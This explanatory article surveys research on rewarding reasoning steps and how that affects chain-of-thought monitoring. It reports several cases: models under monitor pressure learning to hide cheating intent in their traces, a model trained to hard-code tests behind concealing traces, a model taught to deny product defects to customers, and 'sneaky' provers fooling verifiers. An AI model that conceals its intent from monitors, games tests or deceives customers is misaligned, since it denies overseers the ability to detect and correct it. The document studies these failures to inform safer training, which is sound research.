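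ProcessBench shows that steps are hard to define even in mathematics. Some models split their solutions into many fragments and others into long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions again before anyone labeled the steps. The results on Omni-MATH support the doubts about model-generated labels.

DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning. It also cautioned that its own failure with these models did not show that the approach could never produce a good reasoning model.

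### Labels that do not depend on the answer

The maze derivation applies only to labels computed from outcomes. A person, a model or a proof checker that compares a step with the problem can reject the step even if every continuation from it succeeds. Labels made this way can therefore catch wrong steps that continuation labels miss, but they have drawbacks of their own.

Human labels are expensive, and experts disagree about hard problems. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them. They kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. Human labels may also suit one model's writing better than another's.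 Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions by a version of GPT-4. Wang, Li and colleagues found their own labels better for choosing among Llama's solutions, and they think the difference between the two models' solutions is part of the reason, though they also had four times as much data.

A model judge is cheap but tends to miss errors. The 72-billion-parameter judge that labelled the 860,000 solutions passed 90.9% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench but found the error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that judges miss errors, and that they do worse on flawed solutions as the problems get harder. Judges do much better when they reason before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, found 74.8% of the Omni-MATH errors and passed 91.7% of the correct solutions.

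Judges that write out their reasoning can also be misled by their own text. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that once such a judge had marked one step wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps wrong, and that its scores tended to cluster near 0 and 1. *GPRM* (2026) deliberately has its judge read all its earlier verdicts before each new one. This lets the judge consider the solution as a whole, but could also spread a mistaken verdict. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who proved the limits of judging a step only by what precedes it, also check whether each step can support the next one, then trace the first visible failure back to its likely source.

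Formal checking gives the most reliable labels, but only for reasoning that can be expressed formally. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates step labels from planning problems written in a formal language. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical deductions that a prover has verified. They insert an error at a chosen step, recompute everything after it as if the false conclusion were true, and translate both chains into ordinary language. The two chains share a valid beginning, and the position of the first error is known because Chi and Wang chose it.

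To make sure the inserted step is an error, they usually check whether its conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and discard the example if it does. They would probably discard the manatee slip, because 16 organs per manatee does follow from the earlier steps, though not by the faulty step's reasoning. For errors such as applying a rule backwards, they check the form of the inference instead, so some steps with true conclusions and bad reasoning remain in the data.

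Training on these pairs helped with logic problems. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem, the chosen solutions' average score over seven benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, compared with 57.5% for the best competing scorer. With a Qwen model, the lead over the best competitor was only half a point. On ProcessBench, 20,000 examples raised the Llama scorer's F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, so some of the skill carries over from logic to mathematics. That is still far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with a different base model.

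Chi and Wang also asked leading models to check 100 of their synthetic traces, each seven to ten steps long. GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of traces. For Gemini 3.1, the figures were 94.1% and 82.5%. They infer that finding the first error is a separate skill from judging steps. The gap could also arise because finding the first error requires judging every earlier step correctly. If each of GPT-5's verdicts had an independent 86.6% chance of being correct, it would find a first error at the fifth step only 49% of the time.

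The inserted errors come from a fixed set of templates, which Chi and Wang acknowledge may not cover the mistakes models make in open-ended reasoning. Few scorers exist for such reasoning. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific problems, identifies only two open process reward models trained exclusively on subjects other than mathematics.

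## What rewarding the steps does to them

When a model's answer doesn't depend on what its trace says, a developer can demand better steps almost for free. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, plus λ times a score S for the steps. For a question X and a trace T, the average reward is then

P(right answer | X) + λ × E[S(X, T)]

The trace affects only the second term, so training can raise the step score without reducing accuracy. A user can therefore get a correct derivation along with a correct answer. For the same reason, an overseer can't tell from a high step score how the model reached its answer, and the written steps may have played no part in it.

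If the answer does depend on the trace, T belongs in both terms. Requiring good steps then raises accuracy if good steps lead to right answers, and lowers it if the grader scores the model's most useful text poorly.

No real model fits the formula exactly, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training one can disturb the other. Some results come close, though. Kim, Wang and colleagues' chess model chose moves about as accurately when they also rewarded the correct claims in its trace. R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek trained it to keep its traces in one language.

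There is also direct evidence that rewarded steps can become decoration. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, with grading deliberately flawed so that any negative answer earned the same reward as the correct one. A second model, the monitor, checked the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the Qwen model earned more if it passed this check. One problem described two melting snowballs, one twice as wide as the other, and asked how much of the smaller is left when half of the larger has melted. The Qwen model wrote about volumes and surface areas, concluded that half was left, and answered −50, but the monitor judged the work genuine.

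The correct answer is about 1/5, so the trace was wrong as well as unused. A careful check of the steps would have caught that error, but it would have passed a trace that correctly reached 1/5, and the model could still have answered −50.

### The conflict with monitoring

An unrewarded trace is useful to an overseer partly because the model isn't penalized for what it writes there. Training pushes the model's answers to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI compares the trace, by contrast, to a private space with no penalty for "thought crimes". Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's internal activations, which may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Rewarding the trace's content can remove this difference between the trace and the output. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model under strong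 pressure from a monitor that read its trace learned to hide its intent there and kept cheating.

Many developers therefore avoid rewarding traces for how they look. The January 2026 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", other things being equal. It also does not recommend that companies publish raw traces, because public attention would create pressure to sanitize them.

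*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post, quotes an objection to the convention from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He points out that all training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to allow rewarding outputs but forbid rewarding anything else. The opposing argument is that training against a detector leaves behind the misbehaviour it can't detect and ruins the detector as a test. The post tentatively favours using some detectors in training and reserving others for evaluation. That seems sensible, but it works only if the detectors have different weaknesses, since a model that learns to fool one may also fool a similar one.

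It is unsettled whether process supervision counts as the forbidden kind of pressure. Korbak and colleagues treat it as direct pressure on the trace, and their examples include rewarding valid steps, shorter text, a certain style and the absence of offensive content. The Forum makes an explicit exception for it, saying future research may show that process supervision is right even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

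### Validity, appearance and use

The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate rewards by what the grader has to compare. A grader needs only the trace to reward its appearance, but must compare the trace with the problem to reward validity and with the answer to reward use. As the salt-marsh problem shows, a trace can earn any one of these rewards without having what the other two measure.

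| Reward for | The grader compares | A trace that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | nothing beyond the text | fluent lines about canned peas and broth |
| Validity | the trace with the problem | the five correct steps, from a model that had already worked out 14 |
| Use | the trace with the answer | a miscount of 20 manatees, carried through to the wrong answer, 1 |

These rewards also differ in how they treat an honest admission. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes two visible tests, and it writes in its trace, "the tests only use 3 and 7, so I'll return those two results directly". A grader that checks how the steps look will probably mark this down. A grader that checks whether the steps are valid has no obvious reason to, since the statement is true and the plan would pass the tests. A grader that checks whether the model uses the steps should approve, provided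 the program does what the trace describes.

A pure validity reward therefore puts less pressure on a model to hide things than an appearance reward does. Mathematics is the easy case because a grader can check whether a step follows without considering whether anyone approves of it. But the safety argument for process supervision also requires people to withhold reward from steps they don't endorse, such as a written plan to cheat. The model can avoid that penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down, and the second may be the smaller change.

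A learned grader meant to measure the validity of steps may partly measure their appearance. Xu, Dong and colleagues found that reward models often rank solutions nearly as well when they aren't shown the question. An exact checker such as iGSM's avoids this problem, but few tasks have one.

### Good traces before reinforcement learning

The gentlest remedy is to give the model a few good examples before reinforcement learning, without rewarding the trace itself. These examples can have a lasting effect because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever kind of trace a model already writes. Across the 40 tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) before training had a rank correlation of 0.40 with its value afterwards.

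Their fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, which raised CIR on eight tasks where it had been near zero, also raised the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). By the end of the reinforcement learning that followed, SR was below 0.1 with no explanations, between 0.45 and 0.5 with two or eight, about 0.65 with 64, and about 0.75 with 512. Even two or eight explanations raised CIR, to between 0.18 and 0.28.

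Only the answer earned a reward, so no grader was judging the steps and the model had no one to fool with them. It presumably kept writing out intermediate results because they helped. This is the best reason to try the method first, and trying it takes little effort when eight examples make a visible difference.

The weakness of starting with good example traces is that nothing ensures the model keeps reasoning that way afterwards. The chess models started from regular, checkable traces, yet rewarding only the format and the move made Qwen3-8B less likely to play the move its own trace rated highest. The effect of good examples probably lasts when the model needs the steps to earn its reward and fades when it doesn't. The choice of problems matters too. Xiong and colleagues found that early gains in monitorability depend on the training data, and they single out data that require a model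 to follow instructions.

### Adding a reward for use or sufficiency

Yu and colleagues also tried paying for the two properties directly. They added SR or CIR to the ordinary reward for the answer:

total reward = outcome + α × SR, or outcome + β × CIR

To save computation, they measured SR on four attempts per question and CIR at every tenth of the trace's length. Weights of 1 worked best. Both properties rose, and rewarding one generally improved the other. Accuracy stayed level with training on answers alone, and the training required no expert traces. On tasks the model could hardly do at first, the extra reward made the traces more specific but did not reliably improve the answers, because it contains no information about how to solve the task.

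This supports the claim that better steps can be obtained with little effort. It also partly addresses the worry that the steps are only decorative, because CIR rises only if the model's own prediction changes as it reads its trace.

A model might still find ways to raise these scores without reasoning more openly. The simplest way to raise SR is to copy the question into the trace, which gives the outside reader the question they otherwise lack. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues measured a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question before the reader sees the trace. The gains remained, though this test used a smaller model and short puzzles.

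A harder problem is that SR compares two replies from the outside reader and does not take the model's own answer into account. The snowball trace would probably pass even though the model answered −50, because a reader would conclude that half the snowball was left with or without the question. In a task with sound grading, the outcome reward would penalize that mismatch, but the flawed grading also rewarded −50.

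CIR has a different bias, which is to favor traces where the answer's probability rises late. Suppose the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 during a 100-token trace and then stays there. CIR is about 0.04 if the jump comes after 10 tokens and about 0.33 if it comes after 90. The trace raises the probability by the same amount in both cases, but the late jump scores nine times as high. Training on CIR could therefore teach a model to delay the decisive line or pad the text before it, neither of which would help an overseer. Neither measure depends on whether a step is correct, so a model could also score well on both while relying on the wrong quantity.

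### Rewarding information about the output

In a follow-up to the snowball experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and for each output the method asks how much likelier that output is after its own trace than after the traces of the other attempts. For output i and n attempts, the reward is

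(1 / length of output) × ln [ p(outputᵢ | traceᵢ) / average over k of p(outputᵢ | traceₖ) ]

where every probability is also conditional on the question. Suppose a model writes four programs for one task, and the first has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. (Real programs have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The average is 0.275, so the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the program were equally likely after all four traces, the logarithm would be zero. A model that ignores its traces, as the swapped-trace models appear to, would earn nothing.

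The reward estimates the mutual information between the trace and the output, or how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. It requires no labels or monitor, so training gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward so that differences among the most informative quarter of the traces no longer count, which focuses training on the vaguer ones. They also limit how far the output after a trace can drift from what the original model would have written after that trace. Without this limit, training could turn an innocent phrase such as "consider the edge cases" into a hidden signal to hard-code the tests. The limit discourages such signals but does not rule them out.

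They tested the method first on models whose traces they had damaged. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to write programs that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one, with traces that conceal this. The table gives percentages. "Caught" is the share of cheating programs that a monitor flagged based on the trace, and "false alarms" is the share of other programs it flagged.

| Training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Caught | False alarms |
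|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Without the limit on drift | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward for longer traces only | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Detection remained poor, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues call this change in behaviour "replacement" and contrast it with "revelation", in which the model does what it would have done anyway but says so. When they combined the traces of one model with the code-writing of the other, the new traces accounted for most of the improvement. The damaged model could already write correct programs after a suitable trace, and the training made it produce such traces.

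Longer traces do not explain this result, because the model rewarded for length wrote just as much and stayed almost as opaque as before. They may explain more of a result from Anwar and colleagues, who used a length penalty to compress the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The compression lowered the traces' monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss, and rewarding length did about as well.

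The third damaged model had been trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor was reading its traces. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6% of conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After further training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

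Models with undamaged traces also improved. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of a trace predicted whether the reply would be safe with a balanced accuracy of 74.6%, up from 63.8%, even though the traces had become shorter. Anwar and colleagues did not find that these traces had more influence on the replies. Instead, fewer traces set out a plan to help with the request and then were followed by a safe reply. A monitor only needs the trace to predict the reply, but the safety argument needs the trace to influence it.

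Their other evidence on causes is also weak. They looked for passages that measurably shift the probability of the model's final answer. In the compressed model, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% before training to 41.9% after, but the margins of error overlap substantially (30.8% to 43.9% before, 34.8% to 49.0% after).

Because of how the method defines its reward, it can fail to credit steps the model needs. If a model reliably works out that the salt marsh has 14 organs, then 14 is likely after every one of its traces, and the reward is close to zero even if the model needed each step. A trace cannot remove more uncertainty about the output than there was to begin with. The reward can therefore be larger when outputs vary, as programs and conversations do, than when a short answer is nearly certain.

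A trace that carries information about the output may still carry none about misconduct. For example, it may reveal the names of a program's variables but not whether the program hard-codes the tests. Anwar and colleagues proved in the earlier paper that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to help a monitor. On the snowball problem, a model trained with the reward wrote a similar trace and then answered 1/2, which is honest but wrong. Anwar and colleagues leave to later work whether such gains survive further training or hold up when a model is trying to evade a monitor.

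### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An older approach rewards a solution for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics without this reward, rewarding only right answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

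Their remedy is a game played in rounds. In each round, a small verifier first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model then plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover, it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, so a mistake must be subtler to fool it. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged them more reliably, though no people took part in the training.

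The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover never became robust.

Training for readability left the final model less accurate than one trained for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The final model was still much more accurate than the one they started from, and just as easy to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the readable model and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that good steps can be had with almost no loss of accuracy, and it comes from a setting in which the text being checked is also the text the model works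 in.

Kim and Lee train for accuracy and checkability separately. They train a solver for accuracy, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. On school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game scored only 22.3%. They acknowledge that the last score may be low partly because that model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

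The tax disappears because the answer is fixed before the translator starts, as in the formula where the trace affects only the step score. The translation therefore doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that legibility lets a reader verify a solution and "ignor[es] how the prover reasoned about it".

A checkable solution may also be less valid than it seems. The labels in both games come from final answers, so a solution with the manatee slip is labeled correct, and the verifier isn't trained to reject it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that a trace can be coherent line by line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

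### Separate calls that see only the previous text

Developers can also make the written steps matter by controlling what the model sees. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into smaller ones and answer each in a fresh context. For "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", one call might count the members of the first band and another the members of the second, both without seeing the original question. A final call reads the collected answers and replies to the original question.

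They compared this with an ordinary trace and with subquestions that the model answered one after another in a single context. The model was an early version of Anthropic's Claude, tested on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary trace | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
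| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the reasoning as questions and answers was enough to make the model depend more on it. Only separate contexts protected the model from bias, such as a user's hint at the wrong answer, because the hint was left out of the calls that did the reasoning. With separate contexts, the model scored 4.2 points lower than with an ordinary trace. It scored 79.7% without any written reasoning, so separate calls kept about a third of the benefit of an ordinary trace.

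The last call is the weak point because it has the original question and can ignore the other calls' outputs. A stronger model could often answer questions like these without them. The method also relied on prompting alone. Training all the calls together for a good final result would bring back the problem that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found in their loan experiment, where training led the first call to hide nationality in the text that the second one read. Separate calls force information to pass through the text, but it can still be hidden there.

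### Grading the proof and leaving the trace alone

Kirchner and colleagues mention one more way to escape the tax, which is to separate the model's trace from its proof of correctness. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, do this for mathematical proofs. The model reasons as it likes, then submits a proof and an assessment of that proof. A verifier gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. If both texts have the right format, the reward is

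0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment)

The formula has no term for the reasoning that comes before the submission. It also rewards honesty about a proof's faults. A model that submits a proof worth 0.5 and correctly explains its faults gets 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims the proof is perfect, it gets at most 0.50. If the proof is worthless, the model gets 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect.

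Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier only for giving the same score as human experts. It could therefore earn full marks on a flawed proof by inventing faults that weren't there, just as a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. They then trained another grader to check whether the reported faults were real and added its score to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by that grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

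Human experts marked the finished model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. Strict grading of every step in the submitted proofs evidently did not prevent very strong results. Because the graded proof is itself the product, it doesn't matter to the reader whether the model found the theorem some other way.

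This arrangement is useful when the goal is an answer people can trust. An overseer who worries about the model's methods gets only what the unrewarded trace happens to contain. The arrangement also depends on the verifier, and DeepSeek starts each round's proof writer from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same errors. Outside mathematics, few outputs contain their own justification in a form that anyone can grade line by line.

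Keeping rewards off the trace does not fully protect it either. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Developers can also expose traces to the reward function by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with about 8% of the traces while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.
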